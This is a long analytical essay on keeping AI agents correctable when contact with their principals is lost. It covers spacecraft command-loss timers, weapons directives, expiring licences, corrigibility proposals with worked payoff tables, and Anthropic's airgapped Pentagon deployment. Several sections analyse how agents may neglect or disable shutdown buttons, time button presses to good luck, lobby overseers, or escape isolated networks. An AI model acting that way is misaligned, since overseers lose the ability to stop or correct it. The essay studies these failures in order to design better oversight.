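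Safe mode responds to faults that the spacecraft can detect, but from on board, a dead receiver may look the same as a week when Earth sends no commands. For this reason, spacecraft commonly carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a possible fault on the spacecraft and tries remedies, such as switching to a backup receiver or a different antenna. Trying to restore the link is a third possible default response to silence, besides carrying on and stopping.

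A timer can also run out when nothing is wrong. In April 1978, controllers went about a week without sending a command to NASA's Voyager 2 probe. Its timer switched it to the backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The main receiver failed permanently soon afterwards, and Voyager 2 has depended on the backup ever since.

In 2023, the same probe lost contact because it followed its controllers' commands, so greater obedience would not have prevented the loss. NASA (2023) reported that planned commands on 21 July accidentally turned the antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. Voyager 2, then more than 19.9 billion kilometres away, could no longer send data or receive commands.

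Voyager 2 already had a standing instruction to reset its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset, due on 15 October, should have ended the outage after 86 days without any further action from its controllers.

By 1 August, NASA's antennas had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, which was too faint to carry data but confirmed that the probe was still working. The controllers chose not to wait and used an antenna in Canberra to send a powerful "shout" ordering the probe to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

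The scheduled reset didn't depend on Voyager 2 detecting a problem, and an agent might not detect one either. If a principal accidentally orders it to report to a dead address, it could send reports there for months and take the lack of replies as approval. An order to return to the original address every 30 days would limit the damage, even if the agent saw no reason for it. The principal has to make sure that no ordinary command can accidentally cancel this order. If the mistake with Voyager 2 had also cancelled its reset, the shout would have been the only way left to restore contact.

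### Weapons that lose their operators

A weapon may lose contact because an enemy is jamming it, and its mistakes can kill people. The main US policy on this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.

The central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete their engagements within limits set in advance, including limits on time and area, that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

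Under the directive's default, a weapon that loses communications may still finish an engagement if it can do so within the permitted time and area. Once it can no longer stay within its limits, it has to stop, because it can't get more input. The principal of the battery laboratory gave a similar order.

The directive lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure, along with jamming and software errors. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had the same list. Under the directive, designers must minimise the probability and consequences of such failures. This means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The directive doesn't require avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

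The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones whose operators choose the targets. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons were not to select and attack anything that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications.

In some cases the omission makes little difference. The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and a broken radio doesn't change that. The omission matters more for a drone that lets its operator choose targets while the radio works and chooses for itself when the radio fails. Such a drone would count as an autonomous weapon. The text doesn't prohibit it, but unless an exemption applied, senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before use.

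An article in the online defence publication War on the Rocks stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that such weapons are becoming more important because US forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications. It also calls for less discussion of humans "in the loop" and more of the human judgement that authorises force before anyone deploys a weapon, an approach that moves human control to an earlier stage.

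A judgement made in advance can go out of date, however. Suppose a commander permits a weapon to attack vehicles in a valley for two hours, because the only vehicles there are military. Half an hour later a line of refugees drives in, and the radio is down. The weapon is still within its time and area limits, and nobody can withdraw the permission. It now has to tell the vehicles apart by itself. A limit of 20 minutes would have prevented this, but it might also have made the weapon useless.

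The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from senior approval because an operator can step in. For example, the exemption covers weapons that defend a staffed base by shooting down incoming missiles. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. An operator who loses the connection can no longer do this, but the directive does not require the weapon to stop when that happens.

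These rules may change, so the 2023 wording is worth checking against the latest revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September 2026.

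### Permissions that lapse

An end date works best if the principal can keep extending it. Suppose an agent has permission to work for a week at a time, and its principal renews the permission every Monday. The principal can stop the agent by not renewing the permission. The agent also stops if the link fails, whereas an agent that works until ordered to stop would carry on.

If an agent needs renewed permission to keep running, a lost renewal stops a harmless agent, whereas a lost stop command leaves a harmful one running. Requiring renewal is attractive when leaving a harmful agent running would be much worse than stopping a harmless one, and when the agent's work can stand an interruption. It suits the greenhouse AI badly unless someone gives the heating a separate, longer permission. The agent must also be able to tell a genuine renewal from a forged one.

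If the agent enforces the end date itself, the arrangement depends on its corrigibility. Some researchers have proposed building the expiry into the hardware instead. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), James Petrie describes AI chips that stop working unless they have an up-to-date licence from a regulator. He wants to control who can train and run powerful AI, but a principal could use the same mechanism on an AI it cannot reach.

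The licence is a short message with a digital signature that only the licensor can produce. The chip checks the signature against a key it already holds. It needs no connection to the licensor, so someone can carry the licence into an airgapped building on a drive. The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used, or its owner could load an old one again.

A licence can cover an amount of computation instead of a period of time. A chip can count its own operations, but it can't easily detect whether someone has set its clock back. If each chip is licensed for 720 hours of full use, an AI that uses the chips constantly has 30 days, and one that uses them half the time has 60. This fits the problem fairly well, because what the AI can do before a correction arrives depends more on how much it computes than on the date.

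Petrie thinks a firmware update could deliver a basic version on some existing chips, if they have certain security features. He cites public documentation suggesting that Nvidia's H100 has them. Without further hardware changes, someone with physical access and the right equipment could defeat the system, though doing this to thousands of chips would be difficult.

A licence also controls the chips and not the AI, so if the AI has copied itself to unlicensed chips, the copy keeps running. When the licence runs out, everything that depends on the licensed chips stops, including any program that was supposed to shut the AI's equipment down safely. A principal can reduce this danger by having the AI begin its shutdown while some of the allowance is left.

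The AI's users may not want the company that built it to issue its licences. The White House memorandum requires US national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or prevent its use. A developer that could let a military system's licence lapse would apparently have that power. The government could instead hold the signing key and renew the licences itself, but the developer would then lose one of its few ways to stop a flawed system on a network it can't reach.

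### How many signals to miss

Any scheme of regular renewals has to allow for signals that go astray. Suppose a principal sends one signal a day, each has a 10 percent chance of not arriving, and the failures are independent. An agent that stopped at the first missed signal would stop for no reason about every 10 days. If it stops after *k* misses in a row, and each signal fails with probability *p*, the average time until a false stop is

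(1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* = 0.1, the average time before a false stop is 110 days if the agent stops after two misses and 1,110 days if it stops after three. Requiring one more miss makes false stops about ten times rarer, but it also delays a needed stop by a day, because a principal who can stop the agent only by withholding signals must withhold one more.

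The best number depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose each false stop loses work worth 5, and the principal really needs to stop the agent once in 1,000 days. The last two columns show the total loss over those 1,000 days if each day of delay does harm worth 20 or 200.

| Misses in a row before stopping | Average days to a false stop | Days to a needed stop | Total loss, delay costs 20 a day | Total loss, delay costs 200 a day |
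|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 520 | 700 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 85 | 445 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 3 | 65 | 605 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 4 | 80 | 800 |

Stopping after three missed signals is best when the loss from delay is 20 a day, and stopping after two is best when it is 200. At 2,000 a day, the agent should stop at the first missed signal, even though this means a false stop every 10 days. A more reliable link helps in all three cases. If only 1 percent of signals failed, an agent that stopped after two misses would stop falsely about once in 28 years.

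Real failures tend to come in runs, so these figures are too optimistic. A storm that knocks out the radio for five days causes a false stop under every rule in the table. If such storms come once a year, allowing four misses instead of three gains almost nothing and still delays every needed stop. To avoid a false stop during the storm, the principal would have to allow six misses or find a second signal route that the storm doesn't affect.

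Some gaps in contact are predictable. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and interferes with radio signals for roughly two weeks, so mission teams can send their spacecraft suitable orders beforehand. A principal can likewise grant a longer permission before a planned outage, preferably for a narrower range of actions, and return to daily signals afterwards.

The agent could also stop in stages, giving up irreversible actions after one missed signal, starting no new work after two, and stopping completely after three. If failures are independent, it would pause its irreversible work needlessly about every 11 days, usually causing a short delay. But a principal who wanted it to stop could prevent the most dangerous actions within a day. During a brief interruption, the laboratory agent would keep testing electrolytes but leave the salt alone.

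## Whether the agent keeps its link open

Daily signals help only if the agent can receive them. At a remote site, the agent may be the only one who can fix a loose cable or re-aim an antenna, and it may have to choose between jobs inside and outside radio range. Designers of corrigible agents have mostly tried to remove the agent's reasons to sabotage its off switch. That may keep an agent from breaking its link, but it may not give the agent a reason to maintain the link.

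### Utility indifference and the unrepaired button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI watched by someone holding a detonator, ready to set off explosives that would destroy it at the first sign of defection. The threat gives the AI a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the outcome it would otherwise fight to avoid.

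Soares and colleagues apply this to a shutdown button. If the agent observes no press, it gets its normal utility *U*<sub>N</sub>. If it observes a press, it gets a utility for shutting down, *U*<sub>S</sub>, plus a compensating amount:

*f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press]

The first term gives the agent the value it would have achieved without the button press, and the second cancels the value it expected from shutting down. The agent's expected value is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

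The agent therefore has no reason to resist the button, but it also has no reason to repair it. Suppose a loose cable stops half of all presses from reaching the agent, and fixing the cable lowers the agent's utility by 1. The task is worth 100 unless something has gone wrong, which happens with probability 0.2. In that case, the programmers press the button. Stopping is then worth 0 to them, while carrying on does harm worth 500.

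| | Leave the cable loose | Repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff if no press reaches it | 100 | 99 |
| Agent's compensated payoff if a press reaches it | 100 | 99 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 100 | 99 |
| Average value to the programmers | 30 | 79.2 |

The agent leaves the cable loose, and it would do the same if the harm were 500 million. Its normal goal doesn't include the harm, and the compensation cancels any value it placed on shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

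The agent won't spend effort to maintain its link or to cut it, so a link that takes effort to break is fairly safe, but one that takes effort to maintain will decay. The agent will also take a job worth 101 in a valley without reception if the best job within range is worth 100. The principal then loses contact, even though the agent isn't trying to escape correction.

In some cases the agent does care when a press arrives. It plans as though no press will reach it, so it gains by arranging for presses to coincide with bad luck. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 with good luck and 0 with bad luck, each equally likely, and there is an even chance that the programmers are trying to stop it. If it leaves its receiver dead, it expects 5. If it commits to repairing the receiver only after bad luck, at a loss of 1, presses can reach it only then. Two thirds of the cases without a press are then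 lucky ones, and it expects about 6.3. Soares and colleagues show the same fault with an agent that builds a small arm to press its own button whenever a coin lands tails.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the AI should also want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself. Compensation alone doesn't meet that standard.

### A penalty for losing the means of correction

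*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives an AI a reason to maintain the equipment needed to correct it. The paper simulates an AI that runs a car factory. The AI always earns 1 for each electric car. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, and loses 2 for each one after that. Unless it is compensated for this change, the AI diverts some of its capacity to lobbying people to press the button later.

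Holtman then adds a process that disables electric car production at the tenth step, unless the AI prevents it at the third step by giving up one petrol car. The compensated AI won't give up the car. When people press the button after the sixth step, the AI makes electric cars for three steps, until the process disables production, and then makes nothing.

To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 at any step where an agent with the post-press goal could no longer achieve some minimum result. With the penalty, the AI gives up the car. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the AI no new reason to lobby.

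The proof that this agent is corrigible has three conditions. The agent must always be able to preserve its reward function, and must choose to. The rewards must be the same whichever reward function the agent holds, and the rest of the world must not react to which one that is. Holtman illustrates the first condition with an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, and no design stays corrigible in a world that contains one.

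As written, the penalty probably doesn't protect a radio receiver. Its formula measures how well an agent would do if it already had the goal it is meant to adopt after the button is pressed. A factory with a good electric production line and a broken receiver therefore incurs no penalty, even though its AI would never learn of the press. A designer would have to include the receiver in the penalty explicitly.

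Holtman also suggests a permission that lapses unless it is renewed. An operations centre would send signed messages, and the agent would treat their absence as a press of its stop button. But the agent still plans as though no press will come. In one simulation, it interrupts production to improve its assembly line just before a press it can predict, and it never uses the improvement. An agent like this might accept a well-paid job beyond radio range, travel there and stop when the messages ceased, so the principal would keep control but get no work from the trip.

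The agent may also interfere with the link because doing so increases production. In Holtman's simulations, it leaves the button alone if disabling it would reduce that step's production by 1 percent, but presses or disables it if doing so would raise production by 1 percent. A radio uses power, so an agent could switch it off to save power for making more cars. Holtman recommends building the button so that interfering with it always takes substantial resources.

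### Ranking the switch above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives an agent five scores: for deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights make the four safety scores dominate the task score. For the one-round version, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait for the human's approval.

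The human in this model always answers "on" or "off". If the link fails, the agent proposes an action and waits, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. The agent can't repair the link without breaking its highest-ranked rule, because the repair needs approval, which would have to arrive over the broken link. A principal could avoid this deadlock by approving repairs in advance.

The score for switch access creates another difficulty. It is

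−|*p*<sub>before</sub> − *p*<sub>after</sub>|

where each *p* is the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works. Because the formula penalises any change, an agent that raises the probability from 0.3 to 1 by repairing a switch loses 0.7, just as if it had damaged a working one. The formula does reward preventing a breakdown that the agent foresees, since prevention keeps the probability steady. Penalising only reductions would remove the penalty on repairs but wouldn't reward them.

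With this score, the agent should avoid jobs that take it completely out of range, since no task reward can make up for losing a working switch. It might accept a slightly less reliable link, depending on the exact weights. Nayebi's multi-round version adds a rule that no action may increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. That rule would allow the agent to repair the link but wouldn't require it to.

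The guarantee for many rounds also limits how much the agent can care about the future. Nayebi's guarantee requires the safety margins to exceed everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Adjusting the weights is enough only if each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. Otherwise the designer has to cap the rewards. With a factor of one third, an event ten rounds away counts about 1/59,000 as much as the same event now, so the agent would have almost no reason to prepare for a link failure that far ahead.

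### Updates through designated channels

Hudson first gives the agent the option to reject updates without giving anything up, so it has no reason to use resources to block them. Hudson then scores each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent chooses the same work as before but accepts updates.

Suppose the work is worth 10, unplugging a working receiver or repairing a broken one costs 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

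| | Reject updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 10 | 10.1 |
| Unplug a working receiver, then do the work | 9 | 9.1 |
| Repair a broken receiver, then do the work | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does the work and accepts updates, and it leaves the receiver alone whether or not it works. It has no incentive to sabotage or repair the receiver because the scores are calculated as if updates made no difference. The agent would also choose an out-of-range job worth 10.5 over the work nearby.

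None of this violates Hudson's definition, which covers only updates that arrive through proper channels. But Hudson warns that the design gives the agent no strict reason to avoid disrupting a channel when doing so has no downside for it, so the builders have to add one. They also have to maintain the channel or give the agent a reason to maintain it.

One way to do that is to change the original goal. Hudson suggests this for related duties, such as keeping humans informed. If the agent also lost 5 for having a broken receiver, doing the work without a repair would be worth 5 and repairing first would be worth 9, so the agent would repair it. The designer then has to decide how much a working link is worth. In the example of the loose cable, reliable presses were worth about 50 to the programmers, so an agent with a penalty of only 5 would neglect many repairs that its principal wanted.

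### A request that never arrives

Thorstad is most interested in shutdown requests made when an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The agent should obey these requests and shouldn't try to prevent them. Suppose the principal sends such a request, but a storm blocks it.

If the duty to stop begins when the principal sends the request, an agent that carries on because the request was lost breaks that duty, though through no fault of its own. If the duty begins when the agent receives the request, the agent has done everything required of it. Thorstad's argument fits the second reading better. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting and prefers to eat it, but prefers to obey once its owner tells it to drop it. A shutdown request can change an agent's preference in the same way, partly because it is evidence that a human has seen a danger,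 but only if the agent receives it.

The rule against preventing requests doesn't cover every way an agent can lose contact. An agent that jams its own radio breaks the rule, but one that lets the battery run down, or takes a job in a valley out of radio range, may not be trying to prevent anything. Similarly, a doctor on call who lets her phone go flat has failed in her duty even if she never ignored a call. Soares and colleagues' conditions on repairing safety measures and preserving correctability would cover this sort of neglect. A principal can expect an agent to maintain its receiver and avoid unapproved jobs out of range, though not to obey a request it never received.

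Thorstad also drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown. If an agent discovers that its actions would be catastrophic, encouraging people to shut it down may be the right thing to do. To do that, it needs a way to send reports. If it can't reach anyone, it has to decide by itself whether to stop.

### An agent that clings to its principal

An agent can also value the link too highly. In Harms's story "Intrusiveness", Prince asks Cora for a spaceship. She realises he couldn't spot some of its possible flaws, so she starts teaching him spaceship engineering. He complains and tells her just to build it. She obeys, but warns him about the added risk and keeps checking important decisions with him when she could have guessed his answer. Harms lists this as a downside of corrigibility.

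Frequent questions can weaken oversight even when the link works. An agent that takes one action a second and asks its principal about 1% of them will send 864 questions a day. If each takes two minutes to answer properly, answering a day's questions will take almost 29 hours. The principal will probably start approving actions without reading the questions.

An agent that cares too much about contact may also abandon useful work to restore it. Suppose losing the link lowers an agent's utility by 10,000 and completing its task raises it by 100. The agent will give up the whole task to cut the chance of losing the link by just over one percentage point. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

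Holtman finds a similar problem with a large penalty for changes to the agent's reward function. Such a penalty may lead the agent to build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. An attacker can also extort two cars from the agent by threatening to change the function, even if the threat isn't very credible. If an agent had a large penalty for lost contact, anyone who could plausibly threaten its antenna could blackmail it in the same way.

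Sometimes the principal wants the agent to be out of contact. An agent that treats every broken link as a fault might refuse to survey a cave, or might follow its principal out of the room, as Ink did. On an isolated network, it might look for a way to connect to the outside. An agent that values its principal's control, rather than contact itself, would accept the separation and ask beforehand what to do while out of contact.

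Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying correctable. A principal can give a rough answer for a particular job. The principal might let the laboratory agent spend up to an hour a day on its radio, and require it to collect its questions into one daily message and leave radio range only for approved trips with a fixed return time. These limits would prevent the worst neglect of the radio and the worst pestering of the principal, though an hour might occasionally be too short to fix the radio.

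### Deciding whom to obey when contact returns

A message that arrives after months of silence may come from the principal, a successor or a thief. Before contact ends, the agent can store a public key and then accept only orders signed with the matching private key. A valid signature shows that the sender has the private key, but the sender could still be someone other than the principal, or be acting under threat. If the principal has lost the key, the agent will reject the principal's own orders.

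Dividing the authority among several people reduces both risks. Suppose each private key independently has a 10 percent chance of being lost during a long absence and a 2 percent chance of being stolen. With a single key, the principal has a 10 percent chance of being locked out, and an impostor has a 2 percent chance of getting in. If the agent requires signatures from any two of three keyholders, those chances fall to about 2.8 percent and 0.12 percent. The keyholders can also appoint a successor if the principal dies. However, two of them could conspire to take over the agent.

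A genuine order may still be out of date. An order to resume work might travel by a slow route and arrive after a later order to stop. If the principal numbers every order, the agent can follow the highest number and notice when one is missing. But even the latest order may rest on old information. Suppose the principal has not yet read a report that a sample is valuable, and orders the laboratory agent to throw it away. If each order also identifies the last report the principal has read, the agent can tell that the principal has not seen this one. It can keep the sample, explain why and ask for confirmation, since throwing it away later will do no harm.

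How much proof the agent should demand depends on the order. Suppose obeying an order to release dangerous materials is worth 10 if the order is genuine but does 500 in harm if it is fake. The agent should obey only if the probability that the order is genuine exceeds 500/510, or about 98 percent. Obeying an order to stop a process might instead be worth 500 if the order is genuine and lose only 10 in work if it is fake. The agent should then obey if the probability is above about 2 percent. Such a low threshold makes it easy for an enemy to halt the agent with fake orders, so it suits an agent running a laboratory much better than one running a ventilator.

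Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave. The constitution asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with instructions to be more cautious.

The constitution also covers a compromised chain of authority, for instance when someone has stolen Claude's weights or someone at Anthropic is attempting unauthorised training. If Claude has strong evidence of such a compromise, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and its usual obedience and become safely passive. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Silence alone would hardly count as strong evidence, so Claude would still need a different default for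 an ordinary loss of contact.

This policy limits the harm when Claude wrongly refuses its genuine principal. The principal loses Claude's help for a while but can still shut it down or retrain it. The drawback is that a thief can retrain it too. Anthropic accepts this because if Claude could resist whenever it doubted its principal, a mistaken or badly motivated Claude could use that doubt as an excuse to resist Anthropic.

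The protection is weaker when the principal can reach the AI only by sending it messages. People in a data centre can shut down a passive AI or replace its weights without its help. If a distant probe wrongly rejects its principal's key, it may reject every message, including the stop command and the repair. Its builders could add a simple receiver, separate from the AI, that accepts a recovery code and restores an earlier version of the software, but anyone who stole the code would also gain control of the probe.

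The principal needs to check the agent as well, because someone may have altered it while it was out of contact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proof that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so a principal could test the agent on a short task before restoring its wider permissions. However, an attacker could program the agent to behave well until the test was over.

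## Airgapped deployment and the loss of later correction

An airgapped network makes an agent much harder for an attacker to alter and keeps the agent from acting directly on the outside world. But the company that built the agent is usually outside the network too, so if it discovers a flaw after delivery, it can't see whether the flaw is doing damage, send a repair or turn the agent off.

### What an airgap blocks in each direction

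If the isolation holds, an AI on an airgapped network can't email strangers, spend money, break into another company's computers or copy itself to a rented server. In some tests in 2026, the isolation failed. Even when it holds, the AI's errors can spread between machines inside the network, and people who act on what the AI tells them can carry those errors outside. The airgap also blocks the automatic reports that would otherwise show the developer how the AI is doing.

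An airgap keeps out forged orders and hostile web pages, but it also blocks the developer's usual means of correction. The developer can't watch for misuse, patch the model, withdraw a bad version from every customer at once, or shut the whole service down, as it could with an online service.

The operators inside the airgap can still stop and redirect the AI, but they may not be able to repair it. Training a flaw out of a large model takes access to its weights, a lot of computing power and people who know how the developer trained it. The operators may also need legal permission. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, explains that the Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify and upgrade military AI systems.

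Whether an airgap reduces the harm from a flaw depends largely on who would notice it. Suppose a flaw does harm worth *h* a day inside the network and, if the AI is connected, a further *H* a day outside. If correction takes *t*<sub>online</sub> days for a connected system and *t*<sub>airgap</sub> days for an isolated one, the airgap does better when

*h* × *t*<sub>airgap</sub> < (*h* + *H*) × *t*<sub>online</sub>

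Suppose the developer can fix the connected system in a day, while the isolated network's operators accept a new version every 90 days and then test it for 30. A fix finished at a random time waits an average of 45 days for the next delivery and another 30 for testing, or 75 days. The airgap then reduces total harm only if the flaw would do more than 74 times as much harm outside the network as inside.

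If the operators notice the flaw themselves and stop the AI within a day, the airgap does better for any *H* above zero. It protects well against a conspicuous error that would otherwise spread, but poorly against a subtle one that only the developer would recognise, such as a tendency, discovered at another customer's office, to mistranslate one dialect. At one action a second, an agent would take about 6.5 million actions during those 75 days.

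The one advantage of slow updates is that they also delay the developer's mistakes. If a new version is worse than the old one, the 30 days of testing may reveal this before anyone relies on it.

### Answers from an isolated system

Researchers were studying isolated AI long before very capable systems existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

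An Oracle's answers are useful only if they can change what a reader does or believes, so every useful answer also gives the Oracle some influence. An Oracle with no influence would therefore not be worth building.

Limiting the Oracle to yes-or-no answers reduces its influence without removing it. With one answer, it can select between two courses of action, and with 20 it can select among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. An engineer would want a full bridge design because it selects from vastly more possibilities.

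Shutting down the Oracle doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers. Suppose engineers use its answers to build a bridge and later find an error in its reasoning. They can switch the Oracle off in a second, but the bridge will still have the flaw, and finding every other decision that relied on the same reasoning may take months.

People can reduce this danger by checking answers before they act. That works well for a bridge design, because engineers can calculate independently whether it will bear its load, but less well for advice about whether a foreign government is bluffing. A corrigible Oracle would help by stating its doubts and setting out its reasoning in a form that people could check. An airgap can't make up for an Oracle that lacks these habits, because it is meant to let the answers through.

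Harms supports airgapping AIs during experiments. In a laboratory, the researchers can be both the principal and the developer, so everyone needed for a correction is already there. They can watch the AI fail, stop it, change its training and try again. Airgapping loses much of this advantage when the AI moves to a customer's own closed network.

### Claude on classified networks

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made one such arrangement public. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

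Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

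The Pentagon argued, in part, that Anthropic's safeguards gave the company a veto over military operations. Anthropic's lawyers replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, that the company has no access to Claude once the model is running in a classified environment, can't see how anyone is using it, and has no technical means of altering or disabling it. They said Anthropic can influence Claude's behaviour only before deployment, and that the government tests and approves every model before deploying it.

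Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government stopped disputing it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, found that the company "undisputedly lacks" such access. Her ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), also describes what the separation does to Anthropic's safeguards:

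| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model before handing it over |
| Monitoring | Detects activity Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Users agree to its limits | A contract that Anthropic can't enforce technologically |

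Only the training lets Anthropic affect what the model does after delivery, and it can't adjust that training once the model is inside.

A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows how correction works when the developer can be reached. The agency was using a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. If a model on a classified network refused similar prompts, Anthropic would find out only if someone told the company.

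### What the courts decided

On 25 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations 2–1. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the law concerned what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

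The ruling didn't depend on Anthropic being able to reach a running model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the Pentagon would still be worried because the model was unpredictable.

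On this view, each new version carries its developer's choices onto the closed network. A refusal Anthropic trained into Claude still works without an outside connection, much as a standing instruction does. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

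Testing before deployment partly addresses this worry. Testers can find a model's common refusals, but they can't try every situation that might come up in a war. Developers can also make a model more willing to help. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its commercial models may refuse to work with.

Unlike Katsas, Lin described the usage policy on Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a company that can't police a classified network can still train a model before delivery to refuse a task. The government's briefs in California relied repeatedly on the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those refusals came from a commercial model and are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. The government also conceded in that case that Anthropic's technology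 was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the law do. In her view, Congress meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, and an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product is not such a threat. She warned that a contractor in Anthropic's position would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the designation.

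In California, Lin had struck down the other designation a month earlier. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law behind that designation, which requires an "adversary". The D.C. majority considered the two rulings compatible because the law in its case refers to "any person".

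On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The majority's reading of the law may therefore not last. The technical facts don't depend on that reading, since neither side now claims that Anthropic can change the model inside a classified network.

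### Correction by replacement

If Claude has a flaw that the operators of an airgapped network can't work around, they have to replace the model. Someone inside must first notice the flaw and be allowed to describe it to the developer. The developer then trains a new version, the government tests it, and the operators install it and retire the old one wherever it is running.

An airgap separates the operators who see a model fail from the developers who understand the failure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". But if the prompts that caused a failure are classified, the operators may be able to send only a vague description of it. Anthropic would then have to reproduce the fault from that description and might fix a different fault.

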